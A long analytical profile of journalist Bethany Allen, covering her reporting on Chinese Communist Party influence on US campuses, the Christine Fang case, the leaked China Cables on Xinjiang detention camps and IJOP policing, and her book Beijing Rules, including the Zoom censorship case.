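# Bethany Allen (Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian): her career and her reporting on China

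## Training in China and reporting at Foreign Policy and Axios

Bethany Allen is an American journalist who investigates how the Chinese Communist Party (the Party) uses its power inside China and abroad. For most of her career she wrote as Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian. Her 2023 book, *Beijing Rules*, was published under the shorter name, but The Wire China (2023) still used the longer one that October, and so did Axios (2024) on her last newsletter the following February.

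| Date | Post or work |
|---|---|
| 2012 | Certificate from the Hopkins-Nanjing Center |
| From 2014 | Journalism about China, first at Foreign Policy |
| By August 2018 | Security reporter at the Daily Beast |
| 2019 | Lead reporter on the China Cables, a leak of Chinese government documents about Xinjiang |
| 2 December 2019 | Start at Axios as China reporter |
| December 2020 | Investigation of Christine Fang |
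| 2023 | *Beijing Rules*, on China's economic power |
| 28 February 2024 | Last issue of her Axios newsletter |
| By July 2024 | Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra |

### Nanjing, Yale and Tea Leaf Nation

Allen lived in China for four years. She studied at the Hopkins-Nanjing Center, a graduate school in Nanjing that Johns Hopkins University and Nanjing University run together. She also holds a master's degree in East Asian studies from Yale, according to *Axios hires Allen-Ebrahimian as China reporter* (Ahmed, 2019). In an *HNC Alumni Profile* from her early years at Foreign Policy, she said she would not have had her career without the centre. Her job required her to skim Chinese-language media quickly for English-speaking readers, interview people in Chinese and understand the background to the news. Alumni profiles exist partly to recruit students,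 so some praise is to be expected. Still, her later investigations drew on Chinese university websites and the accounts of Chinese students, so they did depend on those skills.

She was then assistant editor of Tea Leaf Nation, Foreign Policy's China channel, where much of her work was explaining the Chinese internet to Americans. ChinaFile lists her 2015 articles, including one on *duang*, a nonsense word then sweeping Chinese social media, and one on the online reaction when the authorities released five feminist activists on bail. She also reported on the ground that year, visiting a women-only mosque with a female imam and interviewing the Uyghur novelist Perhat Tursun at length. In November 2015 she wrote about the roughly 300,000 Chinese students at American universities, a group she later wrote about again.

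Allen later became a reporter and editor at the magazine. In 2017 she went to Berlin on a fellowship and covered the German federal election for Foreign Policy and The Washington Post. By the end of that year her main subject was the Party's influence in the United States.

### United front work and the campus investigations

United front work is the effort by the Party's United Front Work Department to win over or control people and groups outside the Party, including Chinese communities abroad. In a November 2023 interview with the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York, Allen said the department's interest in Chinese people overseas comes from the Party's reading of history. Sun Yat-sen and other opponents of the Qing dynasty organised and raised money in Japan, Hawaii and the United States before the revolution of 1911 ended imperial rule. The Party concluded from this that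 exiles are dangerous. Its united front work abroad first aimed to weaken support for the Guomindang, the rival party that ruled Taiwan. After the Tiananmen massacre of 1989, many young supporters of democracy left China, and the department set up organisations in dozens of countries and tried to co-opt existing Chinese cultural and business associations.

Co-opted associations are hard to report on because they look much like any others from outside. In the Carnegie Council's *Spotting China's Influence Operations, with Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian* (2018), she explained how she tried to tell them apart. Repeating the Party's current slogans, for example on "peaceful reunification" with Taiwan, doesn't prove that a group has been co-opted, because anyone in the United States is free to hold that view. She looked for the slogans in combination with silence on subjects such as Tibet and human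 rights, and above all for dealings with Party or government agencies. For example, the Overseas Chinese Affairs Office, now part of the United Front Work Department, might invite a community leader on a trip to China. From that, she said, one can guess that Beijing is either courting the group or has already captured it, though the invitation alone doesn't show which.

Allen credited Australian reporters, including John Garnaut and Nick McKenzie, with a decade of work on the same subject. She thought Americans had started asking about influence at home because they had watched the Australian debate.

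Her November 2017 investigation for Foreign Policy examined the China-United States Exchange Foundation, founded in 2008 by Tung Chee-hwa, a billionaire and former chief executive of Hong Kong. According to a critical column in the South China Morning Post, the article tied the foundation to a new endowed professorship and a research project at Johns Hopkins University's school of international studies in Washington, and to grants for think tanks including the Brookings Institution and the Atlantic Council. The foundation's link to Beijing was Tung, who was then a vice-chairman of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory assembly in the united front system. The columnist objected that the article made the funding sound secret, and argued that China was only copying what the United States does.

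The foundation's executive director, Alan Wong, defended it in January 2018, writing to The Washington Post that its money is private. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, says the ties between Wong's foundation and the united front system are "hiding in plain sight". Both claims can be true, since a foundation can run on private donations while its chairman holds office in a united front body. Neither shows whether the money changed what any scholar wrote. Allen acknowledged in the 2018 interview that such influence is often impossible to trace, because academics who censor themselves do it in their own heads.

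Allen's next investigation was better documented but involved much less money. *Chinese Government Gave Money to Georgetown Chinese Student Group* (2018) drew on budget papers and emails from a source who worried about Party influence on campuses. The documents concerned Georgetown University's Chinese Students and Scholars Association, one of about 150 such groups in the United States, which share a name but have no common headquarters. In September 2011, the group told the graduate student government that the Chinese Embassy was giving it $800 a semester, and asked the university for another $750 a semester. Embassy money made up roughly half of its budget. No other graduate group in that year's funding report took money from a foreign government. An embassy spokesperson replied that the associations have to raise funds from many sources, including the embassy, but did not answer when Allen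 asked whether the embassy gave them political directives.

The papers were more than six years old and showed a subsidy for events such as a new year party, not an instruction. Allen later called the sum "not a big deal". It mattered because Chinese students around the country then began to send her information about their own associations, which she turned into a longer Foreign Policy article, "China's Long Arm Reaches Into American Campuses". She spoke to four association presidents. Two were content with close ties to the consulates, and the two who were deeply uncomfortable sent her screenshots from WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. She told the Carnegie Council that education officers at each consulate put all the presidents in their region into one WeChat group, so that a single message reaches everyone. Some messages were political. Around the Party's congress in October 2017, officials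 strongly encouraged the associations to hold study sessions on the thought of Xi Jinping, China's leader.

That is the strongest evidence in the campus reporting because it documents officials asking students to do something political in the United States. It also came from people inside the system, and Allen concluded from it that she should listen when Chinese people told her about their experiences. She also said that most of what the associations do is social, and that students who go along with a consulate's request often have ordinary reasons.

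In April 2018 she reported on a more formal kind of control in *The Chinese Communist Party Is Setting Up Cells at Universities Across America*. A cell, or branch, is the Party's basic unit of organisation. In July 2017 nine students and staff from Huazhong University of Science and Technology formed a cell in a dormitory at the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign, where they were attending a summer programme. Huazhong had sent four teachers with the group and ordered them to set it up. Allen found other cells in states from California to West Virginia. They were usually temporary. Visiting groups formed them on instructions from their home institutions and disbanded them on returning to China.

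Most of the evidence was public and in Chinese. China Digital Times' *CCP Setting Up “Cells” at Foreign Universities* (2018) noted that she had reviewed articles by the universities and by state media, which reported the new branches with some pride. Those articles establish that the cells existed and discussed ideology. She relied on interviews with students to learn what membership meant in practice. One exchange student at Illinois described a lecture before departure on the dangers of Falun Gong, a spiritual group that China bans. The student also said that after the return, students had to tell teachers in one-on-one meetings whether their classmates had shown "anti-party thought".

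According to the article, the cells also had other uses. In 2011, members of one at the University of Athens helped evacuate Chinese nationals from Libya's civil war. But an official military newspaper had described eight overseas cells of the National University of Defense Technology that had to collect written ideological reports from their members every quarter. The student's account of informing on classmates therefore fits a practice that the Chinese military had itself publicised, though it is not known how common the practice was on American campuses.

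### Axios and the Christine Fang investigation

Allen moved to the Daily Beast in 2018. In 2019 she became lead reporter on the China Cables for the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), which coordinates reporting on leaks across many newsrooms. Days after those documents appeared, she joined Axios, an American news site, where she wrote the weekly newsletter Axios China, first from Washington and later from Taipei. It ran for 168 issues under her. The last, on 28 February 2024, led with a joint interview with the Republican chair and the senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, and also covered China's expanded state secrets law. By July 2024 she was at ASPI. *The party’s AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) lists her as Head of China Investigations and Analysis there.

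Her best-known work for Axios appeared on 8 December 2020. She reported it with Zach Dorfman, a national security writer at the Aspen Institute. *Axios Investigates* (2020), the newsletter edition that carried the story, says they spent a year on it. According to Axios' *Suspected Chinese spy targeted California politicians*, American officials believed a Chinese national named Fang Fang, or Christine Fang, ran a political intelligence operation in California between 2011 and 2015 for the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian spy agency.

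Fang enrolled at California State University East Bay in 2011. She became president of its Chinese Student Association and of the campus chapter of APAPA, a national organisation that encourages Asian Americans to take part in civic life. Those positions gave her a reason to invite politicians to events. She then began fundraising, volunteered in the Fremont mayor's office, and attended conferences for mayors around the country. Officials thought she was collecting information about the habits, schedules and friendships of people who might one day hold higher office, though they did not think she obtained classified information.

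The FBI came across Fang while watching a diplomat at the San Francisco consulate whom it suspected of being a ministry officer. It put her under surveillance, and around 2015 officials warned several politicians about her. She left the country abruptly in mid-2015.

The article's evidence is uneven. Allen and Dorfman spoke to four current and former intelligence officials, all anonymous, and to 22 politicians, political operatives and former students who had known Fang. Photographs, event flyers, social media posts and named witnesses such as Bill Harrison, the former mayor of Fremont, document her contacts thoroughly. The claim that she worked for Chinese intelligence rests on the officials' account. Axios could check one part of it against State Department records, which showed that a diplomat with the name they gave was in San Francisco at the time. The claim that she had sexual or romantic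 relationships with at least two Midwestern mayors came from one intelligence official and one former elected official, and Axios could not identify the mayors. Fang did not answer the reporters' messages.

Eric Swalwell, a Democratic congressman who joined the House Intelligence Committee in 2015, suffered more from the story than any other politician. Axios reported that Fang raised money for his 2014 campaign and helped place at least one intern in his office. It also reported that a political operative who saw the fundraising found no illegal contributions, that Swalwell cut off contact as soon as the FBI briefed him, and that nobody had accused him of wrongdoing. The article did not allege that he had a sexual relationship with Fang or passed her secrets.

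Swalwell said in a statement printed by DanvilleSanRamon (2023) that a House Republican nevertheless filed an ethics complaint. The Ethics Committee opened an inquiry in April 2021. Early in 2023, while the inquiry was still open, the Republican speaker, Kevin McCarthy, removed Swalwell from the Intelligence Committee over the Fang allegations. On 22 May 2023 the House Committee on Ethics (2023) wrote to Swalwell that it would take no further action and reminded him that foreign governments may try to gain improper influence over members.

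In August 2026 the White House released FBI files on Swalwell and Fang. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *FBI files reveal former Rep. Eric Swalwell admitted relationship* (2026), Swalwell told investigators in May 2015 that he had had physical relations with Fang "on a handful of occasions", but not a romantic relationship. The FBI had also suspected that his office was promising internships in return for campaign donations. It ran an undercover operation to see whether it could charge him, Fang or others, but did not find the evidence. A 2017 memorandum recorded no violations of federal corruption law by Swalwell, and a closing memorandum found no exchange of favours. The FBI did find evidence that Fang may have broken campaign finance and related laws, but prosecutors decided that national security concerns made a case unworkable. Swalwell's lawyer said that the files contained nothing new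 and that their release was politically motivated. By then Swalwell had resigned from Congress over unrelated allegations of sexual assault and misconduct, which he denies.

The files support the main points of the 2020 story: there was an investigation, the internships were a point of interest, and there was no case against Swalwell. They also show that the account Axios received was incomplete. Axios described Swalwell as a target whom the FBI had warned, but for a time the bureau had also been investigating him.

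### The objection about Chinese Americans

Fang worked through a student club and a civic organisation whose other members had done nothing wrong, and a story about her could make every such group look like a front. People in the article raised this problem. Gilbert Wong, a former mayor of Cupertino who had known Fang, supported prosecuting spies but asked how to do it "without infringing on Chinese American rights". Ro Khanna, a congressman for whom Fang had once volunteered, warned that broad surveillance would deter Chinese Americans from politics. Careless repetition adds to the damage. The Washington Examiner headline *House Ethics Committee closes inquiry into Eric Swalwell’s relationship with Chinese spy* (2023) dropped the word "suspected", although no court had heard a case against Fang.

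In 2018 Allen called the fear of a wave of anti-Chinese feeling "completely reasonable". She responds to it partly by distinguishing the Party from the Chinese people, a distinction the Party tries to erase so that it can call its critics racist. Her main argument is that people of Chinese descent are the Party's main targets abroad, and that they lose freedoms other Americans have when it takes over their newspapers and associations. She told the Carnegie Council in 2023 that the right approach is therefore to ask what Chinese communities need in order to organise freely, not to look at them and "try to find the spies". She blamed Beijing for the suspicion that the Fang case cast over legitimate groups. She also said that many Chinese Americans had thanked her for her articles, though people who write to thank a reporter are not a representative sample.

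This answers the charge that the reporting is hostile to Chinese Americans. It is a less satisfying answer for someone whose club appears in a story because of a consular invitation, and who has no easy way to prove that nothing came of it. Much depends on what governments do with the information, and Allen's position on that has changed. In 2018 she wanted "sunlight" and not "a bunch of prosecutions". She favored more journalism, declassified files, and better enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act, which requires people who work to influence Americans for a foreign power to disclose it. By 2023 she welcomed the Justice Department's turn to indictments, still for the sake of publicity, because an indictment puts on record what a counterintelligence operation keeps secret. She singled out cases against people who harass the Party's critics in the United States.

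## The China Cables: leaked documents on camps and algorithmic policing in Xinjiang

ICIJ published the China Cables on 24 November 2019, eight days before Allen started at Axios. The documents concern the detention camps and police surveillance in Xinjiang, a region in China's far northwest. Nearly 11 million Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people with their own Turkic language, live there.

According to ICIJ's main report, Uyghur rioters killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han Chinese, in the regional capital Urumqi in 2009. From 2013, Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities. The government tightened restrictions on religion and in 2017 began detaining large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims without trial.

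China tried to keep the camps secret, but from late 2017 journalists and researchers documented the system using satellite images, procurement papers and the accounts of former detainees. They thought it could hold a million people or more. In October 2018 Xinjiang's governor acknowledged what he called vocational training institutions. A week before the China Cables appeared, The New York Times published 403 pages of internal papers on how China's leaders had ordered the crackdown. The China Cables, which came from further down the hierarchy, are instructions to the people who ran the camps and made the arrests.

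### The leak and the team

The documents reached ICIJ through a chain of exiled Uyghurs. In *The Karakax List*, a later paper on another leaked document, Adrian Zenz, a German researcher who studies the camps, identifies one of these exiles, Asiye Abdulaheb, as the person who leaked the China Cables. In *Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian*, a 2019 interview for The Diplomat, Shannon Tiezzi asked Allen why the papers had come out two years after the detentions began. Allen answered that leaked documents take a long time to reach the right outlet, and that ICIJ had then spent many months authenticating and researching them.

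More than 75 journalists from ICIJ and 17 media partners in 14 countries worked on the project. They interviewed more than 40 Uyghurs in ten countries. Allen led the reporting. The China Project's *A second major Xinjiang leak* credits the main report to her, but ICIJ's credits also list two other staff reporters, a data editor, a fact checker and several editors.

There are six documents:

- an operations manual for the camps, nine pages long in Chinese, from November 2017;
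- four police intelligence bulletins from June 2017, 11 pages in all;
- a court document from 2018, in Uyghur.

The court document is unclassified, but outsiders rarely see one like it. It records the case of a Uyghur man who urged his co-workers to pray, stop swearing and avoid pornography. The court sentenced him to ten years in prison for inciting extreme thoughts and ethnic hatred. His case went through the ordinary criminal system, whereas the other five documents deal mainly with people who never went before a judge.

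### The camp manual

The manual is the Autonomous Region Party Political and Legal Affairs Commission's *Opinions on further strengthening and standardizing vocational skills education and training centers* (2017). Zhu Hailun, then Xinjiang's top security official, approved it. It has more than two dozen numbered items and refers to detainees as "students" and to release as "completion".

Preventing escapes comes near the top of the document. Staff had to double-lock the doors of dormitories, corridors and floors, and watch detainees during meals, baths and toilet breaks. Cameras had to cover dormitories and classrooms without blind spots. Detainees could not have phones, and could leave the grounds only for illness or other special circumstances, with an escort. Staff were also to place secret informants among the detainees.

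In the camps, detainees studied Mandarin, law and work skills, with Mandarin first, and sat tests every week, month and season. Staff were to get them to repent and confess, so that they would see their past behaviour as criminal. Each detainee had a score for "ideological transformation", study and discipline. The score affected rewards, punishments and family visits, and was one of the criteria for release.

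To qualify for release, a detainee had to have spent at least a year in the camp, earned good enough scores, and reached the least strict of three security zones. Officials also had to consider the detainee's "problem" less serious than on arrival. The camp's evaluation team then checked the police data system, IJOP, for anything new. If it found nothing, the case went through two county bodies to the prefecture for a decision.

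Detainees who completed the initial training were to receive another three to six months of skills training at a separate site, after which officials were to find them jobs. Local police and judicial offices then had to keep them in their "line of sight" for a year. The shortest possible schedule was 15 months of training followed by a year of supervision.

ICIJ connected these items with reports of forced labour in Xinjiang's factories. The manual is consistent with those reports but does not prove them on its own, because the item on employment refers to graduates who want jobs. Other evidence is needed to establish whether people could refuse.

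A manual also records what officials ordered, not necessarily what happened. Former detainees told reporters that some people were released in less than a year. The manual provided for weekly phone calls with relatives and forbade "abnormal deaths", but families abroad heard nothing for long periods, and witnesses described deaths from poor conditions and lack of medical care. The document is better evidence for the locks and the scoring, which the authorities had good reason to enforce, than for the protections for detainees.

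### How IJOP produced lists of suspects

The bulletins concern the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, or IJOP, the police data system that lists people in Xinjiang as suspicious. Human Rights Watch had already revealed the system and reverse-engineered the phone app that officers use with it. The leak revealed the orders sent out with the lists. Together, the two sources show the process from collecting data on people to sending them to camps.

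According to Human Rights Watch, the policing system first collected data from checkpoints, cameras with facial recognition, spyware on phones, devices that identify nearby phones and computers over Wi-Fi, and parcel deliveries. The app prompted officers to add a person's height, blood type, education, recent travel and electricity readings, among many other details. Chinese embassies and consulates supplied information on people abroad.

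IJOP then tagged people and compiled lists of those it flagged as suspicious. People could be flagged for ordinary behaviour such as praying daily, travelling abroad or often leaving home by the back door. The regional command sent the lists to the prefectures, with notes in Zhu's handwriting telling Party secretaries to act quickly. Local police, Party work teams and groups of ten households that watched one another went to people's homes to question and check them. Officials then chose criminal detention, a camp, interrogation or surveillance based on the type and weight of a person's tags. They reported the result upwards, in some cases within three days, and entered more data into IJOP as they went.

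The clearest example of this is the Autonomous Regional Party Committee Command's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017). It covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from 19 to 25 June 2017, when IJOP produced 24,412 names.

| Outcome | People | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to "education and training", meaning the camps | 15,683 | 64.2% |
| Criminally detained | 706 | 2.9% |
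| Placed under "preventative surveillance" | 2,096 | 8.6% |
| "Temporarily unable to be detained" | 5,508 | 22.6% |
| Not accounted for | 419 | 1.7% |

Officials thus detained 16,389 people, or about 67% of the list, within a week. (ICIJ describes the 706 as formally arrested.) The bulletin gives practical reasons for the shortfall. Some people had moved away or lived elsewhere, and some had phones registered under false names. Others were using someone else's identity papers, or had died while another person kept using theirs. Officials could not identify some people at all. The bulletin also describes public officials and university students as "difficult to handle".

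The Irish Times' *China Cables* concluded that the authorities thought almost everyone on the lists worth detaining. Of the 18,485 cases officials had settled, 89% ended in detention. The figure of 67% is lower because it also counts the 419 and thousands of people whom officials had not yet managed to deal with. The command was still not satisfied. It called the people whom officials could not check "risks within risks" and told the prefectures to track them down.

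The other bulletins show what could put someone on a list. *Bulletin No. 9* (2017), from the same command, concerns 4,122 people who had used one identity card to open and close an account at least three times. *Bulletin No. 20* (2017) covers Zapya, a file-sharing app that the police associated with extremist videos. IJOP screened 1,869,310 Uyghur users and picked out 40,557 who had several "harmful tags" and belonged to suspect groups, including unauthorised imams and their associates. Local officials had to investigate each of them and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion to "concentrated training". That reverses the usual burden of proof, and none of the documents defines terrorism or extremism.

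ICIJ's main report somewhat overstates this part when it says hundreds of thousands of people were flagged just for using popular phone apps. The bulletin shows a screening of nearly two million people, but the resulting list included about 2% of them, and app use was only one of the grounds for inclusion.

*Bulletin No. 2* (2017) extended the search abroad. IJOP had found 1,535 people from Xinjiang who had taken foreign nationality and applied for Chinese visas. The police believed 75 of them were in China, including 26 Turkish, 23 Australian and five Canadian citizens. If officials could not rule out terrorism, they were to deport those who had given up Chinese citizenship and send the rest to a camp. The bulletin also covered 4,341 people who had obtained documents from Chinese embassies and consulates. Border officers were to arrest any suspects among them who were still abroad "the moment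 they cross the border". Allen, who had spent two years reporting on consulates and Chinese students, saw this as further evidence that Chinese missions serve as bases for controlling people overseas.

### Whether an algorithm made the arrests

The bulletins indicate that IJOP chose whom to investigate and that officials, under heavy pressure to detain, decided what to do with those people. This is a more modest role for IJOP than the phrase "Arrest by Algorithm", in the title of ICIJ's main report, suggests. James Mulvenon, an expert on classified Chinese documents whom ICIJ consulted, went further than the title and described IJOP as a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgment with artificial intelligence.

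The prefecture figures in Bulletin 14 support the same conclusion. Officials in Hotan detained about 92% of the people on their list, while officials in Kezhou detained about 32%. These rates are approximate because the prefecture totals add up to 200 more than the stated 24,412, and the lists may have been of different kinds. Still, a gap that wide suggests that local decisions and capacity mattered a good deal. Human Rights Watch (2020) found the same sequence in a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu, another of the four prefectures. IJOP apparently flagged people, and officials then evaluated them and sent them to the camps.

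The documents do not show how IJOP chose its names. ICIJ refers to an "as-yet-unknown algorithm". The criteria in the bulletins are simple, and an ordinary database search could find everyone who had closed three accounts or applied for a visa at a consulate. IJOP may have used machine learning to weigh the tags, as Mulvenon believed, but the bulletins do not describe this. They also do not include an error rate, and officials who detain people when suspicion cannot be disproved would have little means of measuring one.

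When Tiezzi asked whether the detentions could have happened on this scale without advanced technology, Allen said they could have, because the police would have rounded people up at home and at checkpoints on the basis of tips, "or nothing at all". She thought IJOP changed the character of the campaign, above all by making people feel that they could not escape the state's attention. She also thought a system that tries to predict crime was bound to produce injustice, especially when a one-party state defines the crimes.

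### Are the documents genuine?

The Chinese embassy in London called the documents "pure fabrication and fake news". It said there were no detention camps, the training centres existed to prevent terrorism, and trainees had full personal freedom and could go home regularly. It did not identify any specific error in the documents. Allen told Tiezzi that Beijing had attacked the sources instead, with the state-run Global Times accusing Zenz and another scholar, Darren Byler, of working for a US intelligence agency.

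Mulvenon judged that the documents "adhere 100%" to every classified Chinese template he had seen, and Zenz and several linguists also thought them authentic. These opinions are useful evidence, but Mulvenon worked for a US government contractor and Zenz for an anti-communist foundation in Washington, and a skilled forger could copy a template. Agreement with other evidence is more persuasive. Former detainees corroborated the contents for ICIJ, and a forger would be unlikely to hide the deaths and silences they described behind rules on hygiene and weekly phone calls.

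Later leaks have added evidence, though some are not fully independent of the China Cables. Abdulaheb also supplied the Karakax List, a record of detainees, so it does not independently corroborate her earlier leak. The Xinjiang Police Files, which 14 media groups published in May 2022, came from an anonymous source, again through Zenz. They contain more than ten gigabytes of speeches, spreadsheets, police protocols and images from inside the system, compared with only a few pages of text in the China Cables. ICIJ's *China Cables* (2019) project page records that Britain, the United States and Germany called the files "shocking" new evidence.

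The most careful outside judgment is from the UN human rights office, which considered documents from the China Cables and four other leaks (OHCHR, 2022). It verified some of the documents and found them "highly likely to be authentic". It could not verify the rest but saw no sign that they were false. It did not specify which leaks the verified and unverified documents came from, and it based no finding solely on a leaked document. The office also interviewed 40 people, 26 of whom said they had been held or had worked in facilities in Xinjiang. WorldECR's *OHCHR report gives weight to Xinjiang human rights concerns* (2022) reported that the office concluded China had committed serious human rights violations in the region. China rejected the assessment.

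The documents are very probably genuine, but the bulletins cover only two weeks of June 2017, and the detention figures come from one of those weeks in four prefectures. That week's figure of 15,683 therefore can't be multiplied by 52 to get the number of people in the camps. Radio Free Asia's *Newly Leaked Official Chinese Documents Include Operating Manual For Xinjiang Internment Camps* put that number at 1.8 million since April 2017, and a US defence official had said it could be close to three million. The China Cables do not show which estimate is more accurate.

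### The 2020 awards

In June 2020 the Washington chapter of the Society of Professional Journalists gave its highest honour, the Robert D. G. Lewis Watchdog Award, to Allen "with the Reporting and Data Teams" of ICIJ for the China Cables. SPJ DC's *Investigative series on China's massive Uighur internment camps takes top honor* (2020) quotes a judge who credited the reporting with almost immediate results, including moves in the US Congress and the European Parliament towards sanctions on Chinese officials. The New York Times leak had come out only a week before the China Cables, so it is hard to say how much either leak contributed. Allen had told Tiezzi in December 2019 that most governments would not act, because China had become too powerful to punish.

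Her author biography on the bookseller Alibris' page *Bethany Allen* also lists her as a 2020 finalist for the Batten Medal for Courage in Journalism, without naming the work. The China Cables are the most likely candidate, though the medal can cover several years of reporting. According to the News Leaders Association's *NLA Awards 2019* (2019), the previous year's prize covered work published since 2017, and by then Allen was already investigating the Party's influence in the United States.

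## Beijing Rules: her argument about China's economic power

HarperCollins published Allen's first book, *Beijing Rules: How China Weaponized Its Economy to Confront the World*, in August 2023. The book explains why she thinks China has become so hard to punish and how democracies could resist it. Much of it deals with the Covid-19 pandemic, which she had covered for Axios.

### The argument

Allen came to the subject through censorship. In Democracy Paradox's *Can America Fight Back Against the Authoritarian Economic Statecraft of China* (2023), a podcast interview, she recalled an order from around 2018 that required at least 18 airlines flying to China to describe Taiwan in line with Beijing's claim to the island, on every website and in every country. All of them complied immediately, and many now list flights to Taipei without naming a country. At first she and others saw such cases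 as censorship across borders. Then she noticed the Chinese government applying the same pressure to other countries' defence policies and to international institutions, and she found the term "censorship" too narrow.

Allen settled on the term "authoritarian economic statecraft" for China's use of access to its economy to make foreign governments, companies and individuals serve the Party's core interests. The National Endowment for Democracy, a foundation in Washington, had already introduced the term "sharp power" for the ways authoritarian governments manipulate politics and opinion abroad. Allen calls her concept a subset of sharp power, limited to economic means. A regulator who blocks an app until its maker agrees to censor users is practising both, while an agent who befriends mayors, as officials believed Christine Fang did, would be using only sharp power.

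Allen also distinguishes China's use of economic power from ordinary sanctions. *PRC Power Abroad and the Guardrails We Need* (Hui, 2026) summarises a talk in which she described Western sanctions as public, written into law and usually aimed at something other countries also want, such as stopping nuclear proliferation. Chinese measures tend to be unofficial, with no written rules or appeals process, and serve only China's interests. She argued that their main effect is on onlookers, who comply in advance to avoid becoming the next example.

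This contrast was clearer in 2023 than it is now. Allen said in the same talk that China has since written more of its methods into law, though she considers the enforcement as arbitrary as before. She said the Trump administration's economic pressure on American allies has also narrowed the difference.

*Beijing Rules* first argues that obeying the Chinese government is profitable for most companies. The government decides who may sell in a market that many companies think they can't do without, and it makes political obedience a condition of entry. The National Basketball Association lost an estimated $200 million after Daryl Morey, then manager of the Houston Rockets, tweeted support for Hong Kong's protesters in 2019. Allen told the Carnegie Council that consumer boycotts and public shaming do much less damage, and only for a while. Competition also makes it harder for companies to refuse,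 because a rival that complies can take the whole market.

Allen blames neoliberalism more than greedy executives for this. She describes neoliberalism as the belief that free markets and democracy are the same thing, and argues that it left Western governments with few tools for responding when an authoritarian state controls the profits. In Axios' *China's economic tools fill capitalism's void* (2023), she wrote that the United States had told companies for 40 years to obey the law and otherwise make money, so those that follow the Party's line are "simply playing by the rules". She concludes that governments, not chief executives, have to defend political principles, because only a government can change the rules for every company at once. She also thinks it unreasonable to ask a chief executive to give up hundreds of millions of dollars for free speech when the public makes no such sacrifice.

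### The Zoom case

Her most detailed example is a story she broke about Zoom. According to an extract from the book in The Wire China, Zhou Fengsuo, a student leader in the 1989 protests who now lives in New Jersey, wrote to her on 8 June 2020 that Zoom had closed his group's account without explanation. The group had just held an online memorial for the Tiananmen massacre. Its members were long-time US residents, some of them citizens, and they used a paid American account on American servers. After Axios reported the closure, Zoom told Fortune (2020) that it had to comply with the laws of the countries where it operates, and that it had restored the account.

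Zoom is based in California but kept more than 700 employees in China, including most of its research and development staff, because they cost less there. It had told investors that this was a risk. The Chinese government blocked the service on 8 September 2019. Zoom's *Our Perspective on the DOJ Complaint* (2020) says that the block came without warning and that multinational customers, cut off from their staff in China, urged the company to restore the service. Zoom's chief executive flew to China in October to meet officials, who wanted a "rectification plan" explaining how Zoom would comply with Chinese law.

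The U.S. Department of Justice's *Amended Complaint and Affidavit in Support of Application for Arrest Warrants*, which calls Zoom "Company-1", describes the plan. Zoom said it intended to monitor users' communications for Tiananmen commemorations, the Hong Kong protests, Falun Gong, the Dalai Lama and other subjects. The police advised that the report was not suitable for the "US" to see. When the chief executive insisted on showing it to the board, Xinjiang Jin, a security manager in China also known as Julien Jin, said he would delete a statement that the monitoring was "global, not limited to China". China lifted the block on 17 November. Zoom says it never carried out parts of the plan, including software to analyse the content of meetings hosted in China.

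Under the plan, Jin became Zoom's official liaison to China's police and Ministry of State Security. The pandemic then made Zoom far more useful to both. The Carnegie Council's transcript quotes Allen as dating Zoom's growth from 10 million to 300 million daily users to April 2022, but it happened in 2020. The amended complaint puts the surge in early 2020, and Zoom announced the figure of 300 million that April. According to SiliconANGLE's *Zoom retracts claim of 300M daily active users* (2020), Zoom soon corrected the wording from users to "daily meeting participants", a measure that counts a person who joins five meetings five times.

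That spring, Chinese officials told Jin that Zoom had to be able to shut down an illegal meeting within one minute. Zoom's chief legal officer was cutting off China-based staff from American customer data, so Jin turned to colleagues in the United States. After a memorial meeting on 31 May, one of them sent him the participants' names and internet addresses and details of their devices. Around 1 June, Chinese police sent a screenshot of the meeting to the parents of one participant, an activist living in Australia.

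According to the complaint, Jin and others fabricated violations of Zoom's terms of service in the meetings of 3 and 4 June. They opened email accounts, some in the names of real dissidents, joined the meetings with profile pictures such as the flag of Islamic State, and then reported the pictures. On 4 June Jin received 14 reports in about 20 minutes, at a work address that Zoom did not publish. The reports were in English, although the meetings were in Chinese, and many contained the same spelling mistakes. Allen finds it "hilarious" that anyone could believe jihadists, Basque separatists and pornographers would attend a pro-democracy meeting, and says the slightest check would have exposed the scheme.

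Jin obtained one closure that day without a fake complaint. He asked the chief legal officer, who feared another block in China and approved it without establishing that the host lived in the United States. The day before, the same officer had told Jin that Zoom could not apply Chinese law to other countries. This is the best evidence in the case for Allen's thesis, because Zoom already had the right policy and broke it within a day because the Chinese market was at risk.

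The US charges against Jin date from 18 December 2020. They were made in a criminal complaint, which rests on an FBI agent's sworn statement, although the Council on Foreign Relations' *Review of Beijing Rules* refers to an indictment, which would require a grand jury's decision. The complaint accused Jin of conspiring to harass people across state lines and to misuse their identities, and said that he and others had ended at least four memorial meetings. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Eight Chinese Government Officials Charged* announced an amended complaint against ten defendants, including six police officers and two internet regulators. All ten were at large, so no court had tested the evidence, but Zoom has confirmed much of it. The company dismissed Jin and said that his actions had led to the closing of several memorial meetings, and that staff may have given China the data of fewer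 than ten users outside the country.

Allen told Democracy Paradox that Jin began to go beyond the Chinese market in the months after the 2019 agreement. But according to the amended complaint, he had already closed about 15 accounts of US-based users on a single day in June 2018 because he linked them to a Chinese dissident in New York. In June 2019 he blocked five more American accounts over the Tiananmen anniversary. A senior employee in the United States took part from the start, and in 2017 had answered an email from Jin about "illegal" political and religious meetings with "Totally agree".

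So China was already getting censorship abroad before it blocked Zoom, and it blocked Zoom to punish the company for not providing enough. Human Rights Watch's *How Zoom Violated its Own Terms of Service* (2020) also concluded, from the original complaint, that a US-based employee had knowingly helped with the June 2020 schemes. Allen acknowledges that other employees knew about some of what Jin did, but her description of him as an "embedded agent" attributes too much to one man in Hangzhou. Headquarters' involvement fits her own theory better, since China does not need an infiltrator when the whole company has an incentive to cooperate.

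### Hollywood, masks and trade bans

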